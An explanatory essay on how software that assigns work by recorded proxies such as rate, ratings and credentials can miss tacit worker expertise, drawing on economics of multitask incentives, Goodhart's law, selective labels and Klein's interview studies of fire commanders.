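# What AI task allocation by measurable proxies loses from tacit operator expertise

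## What assignment systems measure and what tacit expertise is

An assignment system is software that decides or recommends who gets which task, shift or role. It replaces or assists the supervisor who used to hand out the work, and it relies on what an organisation can record about people, such as speed, hours, ratings and credentials. Experienced workers often have abilities that these records capture poorly. How much, if anything, an organisation loses by assigning work from the records alone depends on what those abilities are and who would otherwise have assigned the work.

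In an invented example, Ruth and Daniel are maintenance electricians in a bottling plant. Ruth does better on every number in the maintenance database. She closes eleven work orders in a shift to Daniel's eight, and fewer of her repairs need redoing. Their colleagues would still rank Daniel first. When a machine stops at random intervals but tests normal whenever someone checks it, Daniel finds the cause, and if they ask how, he says the line sounded wrong. Perhaps one job in ten is like this. These jobs take hours, which lowers Daniel's rate, and the database records them under the same fault code as a blown fuse.

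Economists call the wider practice algorithmic management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers. Adoption was 90% in the United States and averaged 79% in the four European countries surveyed, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD. A study for the European Commission found much lower adoption, with a quarter of Europe's workplaces automating decisions that managers used to make (Euronews, 2025). All these figures cover more than assignment. The OECD lists fifteen uses of such tools, and only three of them (allocating schedules, allocating activities, and matching clients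 to workers) decide who does what. Most of the others monitor or evaluate people, which produces numbers that an assignment system can use.

### How the software assigns work

A clean version of the procedure comes from Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. Their tasks are classifications, such as putting a diagnostic label on a radiology image, and their workers can be people or AI models. The system repeats five steps:

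1. A task arrives, and the system describes it by a set of recorded features, the context $x$.
2. For each person $a$, the system estimates $\mu_a(x)$, the expected result if that person does a task with that description. If the result is simply right or wrong, this is the person's chance of being right.
3. The system applies capacity limits. Each person has a target share of the work, $\alpha_a$, and a counter $Q_a$ that rises by $1-\alpha_a$ when the person gets a task and falls by $\alpha_a$ (never below zero) when someone else does.
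4. The task goes to the person with the highest $\mu_a(x) - \eta Q_a$, where $\eta$ sets how heavily overuse counts.
5. The system records the result and updates its estimate for the person who did the task.

Suppose two people should each do half the work, their estimated chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 on every task, and $\eta$ is 0.25. The stronger person gets the first task. Their counter rises to 0.5 and their score drops to 0.775, so the next task goes to the weaker person. The two then alternate, because the capacity limits alone determine the assignments when nothing in the task descriptions separates two people.

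The system can miss Daniel's skill at either end of this loop. As Wu and colleagues note, a person may use information that the context leaves out. A radiologist, for example, reads the whole image, while the system may have only a compressed summary of it. Two jobs with the same description get the same estimate, even if the electrician on site can see that they differ. At the other end, the basic model assumes that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction, although the method can be extended to delayed results. Staff at a plant may wait weeks to find out whether a repair held, and they never find out how the person who wasn't sent would have done.

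Systems in use can be much cruder. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied software that assigned sanctioning cases to legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The software filled lists of cases to maximise projected output, based on each case's complexity, the date it would lapse, the expected number of days for each legal stage, and limits on analysts' capacity. It did not account for differences in skill or experience. It could not have done so for a third of the lists, because the agency had not yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts when it ran the program.

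According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the EU's AI Act classifies software that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, while routine, low-impact operational tools can fall outside that category.

### The usual proxies

A proxy is a recorded quantity that an organisation uses in place of the ability it cares about. Seven are common.

| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses |
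|---|---|---|
| Rate (units or jobs per hour) | Speed on work that varies little | Difficulty of the job; trouble that a careful worker prevents |
| Idle time | Gaps between logged actions | Watching, checking and helping, which leave no log entry |
| Customer ratings | How the customer felt about the encounter | Quality that a customer cannot judge |
| Acceptance rate | Willingness to take whatever comes | Sound reasons for turning a job down |
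| Credentials | A standard the person once met | Anything the examiners did not test, or the person learned later |
| Years of service | Exposure to the work | Whether those years brought varied cases and feedback |
| Self-description | Interests, and skills the person can name | Skills the person cannot name; over- and underconfidence |

Most of these proxies measure something reasonably well. Rate, for example, is a good guide to who should pack identical boxes. It misleads when jobs differ in ways the record does not show, because the person who gets the hard ones looks slow.

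Proposals for AI systems that delegate work to people rely on the same kinds of record. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe registries that list people's skills, past activity, completion rate and availability. They doubt that central registries would scale, and prefer a market in which people and AI agents bid for tasks and prove their skills with digital certificates. They also propose delegating a task only when someone can verify its outcome precisely, and splitting tasks until that is possible. Splitting makes the proxies more trustworthy by changing the work, but it would not obviously help with an intermittent fault, because nobody can write out the sub-tasks until the cause is known.

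Self-description matters more as language models take on managerial work, since a model can read a paragraph about a person as easily as a number. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, tested AI managers built on OpenAI's GPT-5, including one that assigned every task at the outset by comparing workers' skill descriptions with the task requirements. The human workers were simulated, so the test cannot show how well real people's descriptions predict their work, and the paper leaves open how a manager could infer a new teammate's real capability from limited contact. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, ran a large laboratory experiment in which people who nominated themselves to lead a team did worse than leaders chosen by lottery. This is some reason for caution about self-descriptions, because listing one's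 skills, though different from volunteering to lead, also depends on a person's estimate of their own ability.

### Knowing without being able to tell

Tacit expertise here means skill that improves a person's work but that the person cannot fully put into words and the records do not directly show. The idea that we know things we cannot tell goes back to Michael Polanyi, who starts from it in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have the wrong theory of how she does it.

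Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. People attend to a whole, such as a face, a disease or a tennis stroke, by relying on many particulars that they know only through what they contribute to the whole. If people turn their full attention to the particulars, the performance fails, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball. Recognition works the same way. Polanyi reported that British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which witnesses assembled a likeness. The finished picture was still only one clue among others, although the same witness might pick the man out at once in a line-up. Psychologists later found something similar in fire commanders, who make recognition-primed decisions by seeing a situation as a familiar type and acting on the first workable option.

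On this account, tacit knowledge need not stay hidden. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a movement into its elements, can identify some of what a skilled person does and can help in training. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every element must still discover the knack of combining them.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge into three kinds to examine how much of it could be made explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on the shared judgment of a social group. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers of the book, Collins called relational knowledge tacit "for no deep reason".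 It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. He held that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee.

The three usually occur together in one worker. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but the judgment of how far an acceptable loaf may depart from the ideal belongs to the community that eats the bread. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objected that the evidence for such collective knowledge shows only that people interact, not that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. The dispute matters little for assignment because, either way, the baker's standard varies with the place and the people, and a fixed score would have to be revised whenever the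 standard changed.

Discussions of tacit knowledge in the workplace easily confuse what a person cannot explain with what a record cannot show. Anyone can count the cyclist's falls, even though she cannot explain how she balances. Polanyi described experiments in which people learned to anticipate an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when questioned. The experimenters could still measure the skill. If the database had a separate code for Daniel's intermittent faults, the plant could compare the two electricians on them without Daniel explaining anything.

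### Three reasons expertise does not reach the assignment

Some expertise is on record but the system does not use it. The Peruvian agency had data on each analyst's years of legal experience. Managers gave complex cases more often to the more experienced analysts, while the software's lists showed no clear pattern. Ferreira and Cermeño León read the managers' pattern as tacit knowledge about who suits which case. They may be right, but the pattern they could document was based on years of experience, which were already in the personnel files. Expertise of this sort need not be tacit, and a programmer could easily have added the variable to the software once the agency had hired everyone.

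Other expertise is missing from the records but could be recorded. The Peruvian researchers had planned to count the corrections made to analysts' drafts, a direct sign of writing quality, but could not obtain the measure. Adding a fault code at the bottling plant would fill a similar gap. Sometimes an experiment is needed because no entry about any one person would show the expertise. Weidmann and colleagues randomly assigned each manager to several teams, accounted for everyone's individual skill, and identified good managers as those whose teams consistently produced more than those skills predicted.

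Some expertise is hard to capture in records. The standard of good work may be a matter of judgment, as with the baker, so any score depends on the judgment of whoever assigns it. Or the relevant situations may be too rare. If a dangerous fault occurs once in three years, no electrician will handle enough of them to support an estimate of skill, even with flawless records. This kind of expertise is the hardest for an assignment system to handle, but it is easy to overstate how much of it there is by including everything the current database lacks.

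### What the supervisor knows

Supervisors and colleagues often have soft information, which is knowledge about a worker or a task that is not in the data the system uses. In Peru, it covered analysts' writing quality, their familiarity with a sector's case law and their reliability under time pressure, which team leaders partly knew from working with them every day. The operator's expertise is distinct from the supervisor's knowledge of it, and either can exist without the other. Daniel may work nights, when no supervisor is there to notice his expertise. A supervisor may be able to say in one sentence what Daniel is good at, even if Daniel cannot explain how he does it. A supervisor may also be confident of a talent that the worker does not have.

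Banks have long relied on loan officers' qualitative impressions of borrowers, a form of soft information. But research by Maria Loumioti and colleagues, summarised by MIT Sloan (2017), found that several cognitive biases can interfere with loan officers' use of this information and undermine their decisions.

So an experiment in which software takes over task assignment from managers tests how well the managers knew their staff and used that knowledge. If the managers do no better than the software, their staff may still have a great deal of tacit expertise that nobody was using.

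### Compared with what?

Whether a system loses something, and how much, depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose the two electricians from the earlier example have 100 jobs to divide, of which 90 are routine and 10 are intermittent faults. Ruth succeeds on 99% of routine jobs and 40% of intermittent faults, while Daniel succeeds on 93% and 80%. Each can take 50 jobs.

Assigning the jobs at random yields an average of 92.4 successes in a hundred. Software that has only the overall success rates averages the same, because with equal workloads and identical job descriptions it has no basis for sending any particular job to either person. A supervisor who recognises half of the intermittent faults in advance, sends those to Daniel and assigns the rest at random averages about 93.5, roughly one more success than the software. With perfect knowledge of every job, all ten intermittent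 faults would go to Daniel and the average would be 94.7, a little over two more than the software. The software might do better than a supervisor who plays favourites.

Few studies include more than one of these baselines. *Information Frictions, Algorithmic Matching, and Worker Preference* (Chen, Chen and Lin, 2026) is a registered manufacturing trial with three: random assignment, an algorithm that predicts retention and productivity from workers' attributes, and assignment by managers who have been told which tasks the workers prefer. A firm deciding whether to take assignment away from its supervisors needs a comparison with those supervisors, including their biases. The gap between the software's assignments and the ideal ones matters more to a firm that already uses the software and wants to know whether better records would be worthwhile.

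## Theory: how assigning work by a proxy loses value

The ideal assignment, the most demanding of these baselines, follows a simple rule, which Wu and colleagues derived. If people could take on unlimited work, every task should go to whoever has the highest $\mu_a(x)$, the expected result for person $a$ on a task with description $x$. When each person must end up with a fixed share of the tasks, the best assignment gives each task to the person with the highest value of

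$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a,$$

where $\lambda_a$ is a price for that person's time. The price is in units of results, and it reflects how much the organisation would gain from having a little more of that person available. One way to picture finding the prices is to start everyone at zero and raise the price of anyone who gets too much work, until the workloads match the shares. A strong all-rounder ends up with a high price and gets only the tasks where their strength makes enough difference to cover it. The counter in the procedure described earlier, multiplied by $\eta$, is a running estimate of this price.

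### The performance gap by task type

With two people, the rule depends only on the difference between them. The performance gap by task type is

$$\Delta(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_2(x),$$

the difference between two people's expected results on a given kind of task. Person 1 should get the tasks with the largest gaps until their share is full, and person 2 should get the rest.

An overall average hides the gap because it combines results from whatever mix of tasks came in. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two older language models answering multiple-choice questions. LLaMa-13B got 47% right overall and Cohere Small 32%, yet Cohere Small did better on college chemistry. Someone who saw only the averages would have no reason to send it the chemistry questions.

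With the two electricians, software that had only their overall success rates did no better than random assignment. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, in the long run, a system that learns only people's averages does no better than assigning work at random in the same proportions, however accurately it measures those averages.

Task type can affect who should do a task even when one person is better at every kind. Suppose one person succeeds on 99% of routine tasks and 90% of hard ones, and a colleague succeeds on 89% and 88%. If both must work, the colleague should take the hard tasks, because the gap between them is two points on hard tasks and ten on routine ones. Economists call this comparative advantage. Who gets which tasks stops mattering only when the gap is the same on every kind of task.

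Wu and colleagues found that assigning work by task type beat random assignment at every division of the work they tried, in tests with image, text and tabular data. Most of the "workers" were classifiers or language models, and the only human was an annotator labelling noisy pictures. The tests support the mathematics but cannot show how large the gaps are in a workplace.

### A worked example

Two operators, A and B, run a chemical plant from a control room. Of every 100 tasks, 90 are routine and 10 are upsets, the industry's word for disturbances that push the process out of its normal range. Each operator takes 50 tasks. A succeeds on 99% of routine tasks and 50% of upsets. B succeeds on 97% of routine tasks and 90% of upsets.

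| Who gets the upsets | Expected failures on routine tasks | Expected failures on upsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets all ten | 1.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Random split | 1.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| A gets all ten | 1.9 | 5 | 6.9 |

Each swap that moves an upset from A to B and a routine task from B to A saves 0.42 failures, 0.40 on the upset and 0.02 on the routine task. Going from a random split to the best assignment takes five such swaps and saves 2.1 failures. To produce the best assignment with prices, the price of A's time has to be 0.02 higher than the price of B's. A and B then score the same on routine tasks, which can go to either to even out the workload, and B scores far higher on upsets.

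A reasonable-sounding policy leads to the perverse-looking result in the bottom row. Suppose the plant recognises upsets and tries to assign its best operator to them, but ranks operators by their results on routine work because most of its records cover that. A ranks first by two points and gets the upsets, and the plant does worse than if it had ignored the difference between tasks.

Ranking operators on all their work would be better here, because B's overall success rate is 96.3% and A's is 94.1%. But that ranking depends on how often upsets occur. If fewer than about one task in 21 is an upset, A has the higher overall rate, even though B is still 40 points better on upsets. A long spell with few upsets would therefore also put A ahead in a plant where upsets are usually more common.

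Counting all failures equally also understates how much a bad assignment loses. Across the three assignments, failures on routine tasks range only from 1.7 to 1.9, while failures on upsets range from 1 to 5. If a failure on an upset costs fifty times as much as one on a routine task, the worst assignment costs nearly five times as much as the best.

### When nobody can recognise the hard tasks in advance

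All of this assumes that whoever assigns the work can tell an upset from a routine task, but many upsets look routine when they begin. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this limit for people who hand decisions to an AI system. A person sees only some features of a case. Cases that share those features form a category, and the person has to treat them all alike. For example, a driver who does not know about a hidden driveway cannot take back the wheel because of it.

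The same limit applies to software that assigns work to people. If upsets and routine tasks arrive with the same description, any even split of the work leads to 4.8 expected failures, and the software cannot identify the better assignment that could have prevented 2.1 of them.

B's skill is still valuable in a plant that cannot recognise upsets, but its value then depends on who is on duty. Two operators like B would have 3.7 failures in a hundred tasks, and two like A would have 5.9. So a plant that dismissed B for a slightly worse routine record and hired another A would add more than one failure per hundred tasks, even if it assigned work the same way as before. If upsets are more likely at certain times, such as start-up, the plant can recover some of the loss by rostering B then. An operator who realises halfway through a task that it has become an upset can also call B, provided B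 is on site.

In a related result about averages, Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best system to delegate to can be a better teammate, by any margin, than the system that is most accurate on its own, because a system's performance matters only on the cases it receives. A designer may therefore do well to sacrifice accuracy on cases that users never hand over. Similarly, B's extra skill is worth nothing to a plant that never gives B an upset.

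### Rewarding the task that can be measured

The operators in the example perform the same whatever the plant measures. Real people change how they work when they are measured, and an assignment system gives them a reason to do so if good scores bring better shifts or more hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is pay for teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, like curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate $b$ on measured output. When the second task cannot be measured at all, and the worker would put some effort into it anyway,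 the best bonus rate is

$$b = \frac{v_1 - v_2\,\dfrac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(c_{11} - \dfrac{c_{12}^2}{c_{22}}\right)}.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The terms $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ describe how quickly effort on each task becomes burdensome, and $c_{12}$ describes how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. The worker's dislike of risk ($r$) and noise in the measure ($\sigma^2$) increase the denominator and so reduce the bonus.

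The multitask result is in the numerator, which subtracts the value of the effort lost from the unmeasured task. Each extra unit of effort that the bonus draws into the measured task takes $c_{12}/c_{22}$ units away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable and loses half a unit of effort for every unit the measured task gains, the best bonus is zero. This holds even if the measure is perfectly accurate, so measuring the same task better does not solve the problem. If effort on one task makes the other easier, $c_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

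Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme version for home remodelling. A homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. The builder likes working up to a point and, on a fixed fee, will divide that much effort however the homeowner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder earns more by putting all effort into speed, so the best contract has no such bonus.

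The stark result depends on effort being perfectly interchangeable between tasks and on the builder having no preference of their own. A builder who takes pride in the joints would not stop caring about them for a small bonus. For such a builder, the general formula gives a smaller bonus instead of none.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the prediction in Chinese factories by offering workers a bonus for quantity and hiring inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2013) first reported that workers on a flat base wage produced much more, but their quality fell sharply. Workers already on piece rates produced only a little more, with no loss of quality. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) describes workers as trading quality for quantity in general, but the effect was statistically significant only under flat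 base pay. The distortion is therefore real, and its size depends on what people were already being paid for. The experiment tested only a cash bonus, so it doesn't establish whether the prospect of better shifts has an effect of similar size.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. This holds even when the two workers are equally able. A control room could, for example, score one operator on routine throughput and pay the other a fixed salary to handle upsets. In the example above, where B is better at upsets, this division would suit both the incentives and the operators' skills.

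### Goodhart's law

The multitask model is about where people put their effort, while Goodhart's law is a broader claim about measures used for control. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, repeat his point that a pattern found in past data is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with that version and Marilyn Strathern with making it famous.

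Several different things can go wrong under that name. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, and all of them can affect the assignment of work:

- **Regressional.** A score and the ability behind it never correlate perfectly, so the top scorer is probably also a lucky one. A manager can allow for this by discounting extreme scores.
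- **Extremal.** Strong selection reaches people outside the range where the score was informative. Among ordinary electricians, closing more jobs may well go with competence. The one who closes twenty in a shift may be skipping the tests.
- **Causal.** Score and ability go together without the score producing the ability. Good repairs lead to few call-backs, but a plant that discourages people from reporting call-backs does not get better repairs.
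- **Adversarial.** People work out what the system rewards and supply it, for instance by picking easy jobs or closing a job early and reopening it under another code.

The harm from selecting by score depends on the errors in the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi write a score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G is the desired quality and $\xi$ is the discrepancy, and ask what happens to $G$ as the selected values of $M$ get higher. If both $G$ and $\xi$ follow a bell curve and $G$ varies more than $\xi$, $G$ keeps rising. When the two are independent and $G$ has twice the variance, every three extra points of $M$ at the high end bring about two extra points of $G$. But the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among those selected falls towards zero. A firm in this situation can use the score to find a good group of people, but should not rely much on their ranking within that group.

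The outcome is worse when very large discrepancies are much more likely than very large values of $G$, because an extreme score is then mostly discrepancy. Earlier work had shown that if the discrepancy and $G$ are independent, pushing for higher scores eventually stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies also tend to go with low values of $G$, and there the people with the highest scores have almost none of what one wants. A job-closing rate could behave like this if careless workers can raise it almost without limit while careful ones cannot. The theory can't be used to determine which case applies to a given workplace, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how often real scores have such heavy-tailed errors.

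In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of deliberate gaming, which has exact solutions, a statistician fits a scoring formula to honest records and publishes it, and people then inflate their inputs at a cost. When the cost grows with the square of the inflation, a person inflates each input by its weight in the formula divided by $c$, where $c$ sets how costly inflation is. With weights of 3 and 1 and $c = 1$, people inflate the first input by 3 and the second by 1, which raises the score by $3\times3 + 1\times1 = 10$. So the input that predicted best in the honest data attracts the most gaming.

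In this version of the model, everyone's score rises by the same ten points. The statistician can subtract them, and the ranking of people that an assignment system needs does not change. People still waste effort on inflating their records, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. The ranking becomes less accurate if some people find gaming easier than others, or mind it less. That seems likely in most workplaces, and it would move work towards those who inflate their records most.

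### People who never get the hard cases

Even without gaming, an assignment system relies on records that earlier assignments produced. If A has always handled the upsets, the records show that A succeeds on half of them but not how B would do. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and describes encountering the problem while advising a small-loans company. When a loan officer and the software disagreed, the company could find out who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

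Drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour explains how much we can learn from such records without further assumptions. The uncertainty about a new way of deciding is proportional to the share of cases in which it would lead to an action whose result nobody has observed. In the control room, those cases are the ten upsets. If B took them all, total failures could range from 1.7 to 11.7, depending on how many B mishandled, compared with 6.9 under the present arrangement. The plant cannot tell from the records whether switching would help, although it would in fact prevent more than four failures in every hundred tasks.

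The problem gets worse when the person assigning the work was good at it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses decisions by people, such as judges, who see more than the records contain. In general, one can then estimate only a range for how well an algorithm would have done. To get a single figure, assignment among cases with the same description must be unrelated to how each case would have turned out, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being assigned either way. A supervisor who uses soft information to assign work breaks the first condition. If she sends Daniel, the electrician from the earlier example, only the faults nobody else could fix, his success rate on faults will look poor because she knows how good he is. A supervisor who sends him every fault breaks the second condition.

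An algorithm that always picks the person with the best estimate may never fill such a gap in the records. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the fixed work shares help, because evening out workloads sometimes sends a task to someone who is not the first choice. In their tests, this accidental variety was enough for the simple version to match one that experimented on purpose. But B's share could consist entirely of routine tasks. If the system's initial estimate of B on upsets is low enough, the workload adjustment never outweighs it, and B never gets an upset that would test the estimate.

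The alternative is to give people hard cases partly to find out how well they handle them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested both approaches on applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company, which learned the outcome only for applicants it had interviewed. One algorithm picked the applicants to interview who had the best predicted chance of being hired. The other gave extra credit for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same prediction it chose the one it had less data on. They estimate that the company would have hired 32% of the first algorithm's picks and 27% of the second's. The first algorithm mostly passed over people from groups with little data. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of its picks, compared with 24.3% of the second algorithm's and 9.4% of those chosen by the company's own recruiters.

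A disappointing interview wastes about an hour. A trial upset in a chemical plant may do much more damage, so a plant has good reason to learn slowly or to test people on a simulator. But if it waits, people who never handle upsets may also lose the skill through lack of practice.

### When a proxy is good enough

Assigning work by a proxy sometimes loses little or nothing. When the tasks are uniform, as in packing identical boxes, the gap between two people is the same on every task, so matching people to tasks gains nothing. When tasks vary but the same person is better at all of them, an overall score will pick the right person to hire, or to do all the work if one person can. For the reason given earlier, the score does not determine how to divide work between two people who are both needed, but little is lost if the gap between them is fairly steady across tasks.

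The loss can also be real but small. In the control-room example, random assignment causes 2.1 extra failures per hundred tasks when one task in ten is an upset. If only one in a hundred were an upset, it would cause 0.21. Unless upsets are expensive, a plant might reasonably decide not to pay for the records and supervision needed to prevent those failures.

Supervisors can also use their discretion in ways that harm the firm. *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) found that managers on fixed wages favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability. The favoured workers performed better, but the firm did worse overall. When the managers received performance bonuses instead, they directed their effort towards able workers, whether or not they had ties to them. The managers could evidently tell who was able, but whether they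 used that knowledge depended on how the firm paid them.

Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence for relying on records. The company hired only 10% of the people its recruiters chose to interview, compared with 32% and 27% of the algorithms' picks. The company assigned applications to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. The strict screeners' choices did not turn out better, though they should have if screeners had been spotting something beyond the recorded facts. However, these recruiters read largely the same résumés as the algorithms and never met the applicants at that stage, so they had little soft information to use. The comparison also measures who was hired rather than how well they did the job, because performance data were available for only a small subset.

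In the example, a supervisor does better than a random split only by giving B more than half of the upsets. This is true even of a supervisor who has watched A and B work for years and may know far more about them than a recruiter with a résumé. If the supervisor recognises every upset but gives seven out of ten to A out of friendship, there are 5.6 failures per hundred tasks, compared with 4.8 under a random split.

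## Interview studies of fire commanders and hospital nurses

The control-room example assumed that operator B was better at upsets. In a real workplace, someone has to find out what such a person notices and does, and asking directly may not work if the skill is tacit. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began instead to ask experienced people to go back over one difficult case minute by minute. Their interviews with fire commanders and nurses describe tacit expertise in detail but provide much less evidence of how much it improves results.

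### The 1985 fire study

The US Army Research Institute wanted data on decisions made under real stress, and Klein thought city firefighters would be good examples of experts at making them. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews from 1985 with 26 fire-ground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. The commanders had an average of 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12.

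Each interview covered an incident that had been non-routine or hard to command. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Most had happened within the previous year, though four were more than five years old.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer first described the whole incident without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and worked through it, asking what the officer knew at each point, what he wanted to achieve, what else he had considered and what a less experienced officer might have done. They looked for decision points, moments when someone could have acted differently, and found 156, about five per incident.

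Most commanders said they had not made a decision at all, because only one action had occurred to them. The researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare only two options instead of many, and had thought even this a radical hypothesis. Coders sorted the decision points as follows, counting one unusual fire, at an oil pumping station, separately.

| How the commander decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
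|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation and acted on it | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Commanders compared options in under 12% of cases and relied on recognition in over 80%. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute. Recognition involved remembering one particular fire only three times. In one of those cases, a commander saw a billboard above a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and had the crowd moved back. Otherwise, the commanders had seen so many similar fires that the individual cases had merged into a type.

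The pumping-station fire accounts for eight of the 18 comparisons. An oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the local fire chiefs had never fought a fire like it. They argued fiercely over what to do and spent the third day just planning. The fire took a week to contain, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what to do. Long service had not prepared the chiefs for this type of task, so years of experience, a common proxy, would have been a poor guide to choosing a commander.

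### The recognition-primed decision model

From these accounts the researchers built a model of what an experienced commander does:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, and recognises the situation as a familiar type.
2. The type brings expectancies with it. If the hoses are reaching the seat of the fire, for instance, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds.
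3. It also suggests which goals are realistic, such as saving the building or only getting people out.
4. A typical action comes to mind, with less typical ones in reserve.
5. If there is time, the commander runs a mental simulation, imagining the action being carried out in this particular place.
6. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, moves on to the next one.

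Many decisions stop at the fourth step. In a 1995 talk, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein described a firefighter who insisted he never made decisions. Asked why he had taken his hose into a burning house instead of spraying it from outside, he said he obviously had to, because water from outside would have driven the fire deeper in. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure of the house and the distance to neighbouring houses without feeling that he had a choice.

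A commander's expectancies matter most when events violate them. In one incident, a captain led his crew into a house and sprayed water on flames at the back. The water should have cooled the room, but it stayed very hot, and it was strangely quiet for such a hot fire. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. He had not suspected that the main fire was in the basement. Afterwards he could name the cues, saying that the fire "didn't react normally", but at the time he could not have explained what they meant.

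A rescue shows the last two steps. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the supports of a sign above a motorway, and the lieutenant in charge needed to secure her. He first thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for much the same reason. After looking for another way to use the strap, he settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which fastens from behind. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options side by side.

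The belt, which fits over a firefighter's heavy coat, was too big for the woman, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The lieutenant later realised that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. This had not occurred to him because firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool. Klein said in the talk that commanders take the first option that seems workable, which may not be the best one. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) likewise present the model as an account of how people manage reasonably well, with no guarantee of the best result.

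### A fire in a clothes chute

An incident in the report's appendix shows the whole process, including a mistake. On a snowy December evening in 1981, someone reported a fire in the basement of an apartment building. The captain arrived about five minutes later, saw four storeys of brick with no smoke or flame, and radioed that nothing was showing. He knew this kind of building, so he went round to the side stairs and down to the basement. There he found flames filling a clothes chute, a thin metal duct encased in wood that ran to the top floor.

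The captain recognised a fire climbing a vertical shaft, which crews typically attack from above. How far above depended on how long it had been burning. He assumed that the caller had rung soon after it started, and his crew had come quickly, so he expected to catch it at the second floor. He told a lieutenant to take a hose into the building but did not say where. The lieutenant took it to the first floor, and word came back that the fire had already passed that point. Within about three minutes of arriving, the captain had also sent a second hose to the second floor and a third to the third, but each time the fire was ahead of them.

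He then walked round to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. This changed the type of situation, so he stopped trying to save the building and began to get people out. The front staircase, which had not mattered before, was now the escape route. He sent one crew to search the fourth floor and called for more crews. His engine crews were at the back with hoses full of water, which are slow to move, so he planned to have the new crews protect the stairs and push the fire away from them. About twenty people got out, and the crews contained the fire in about an hour.

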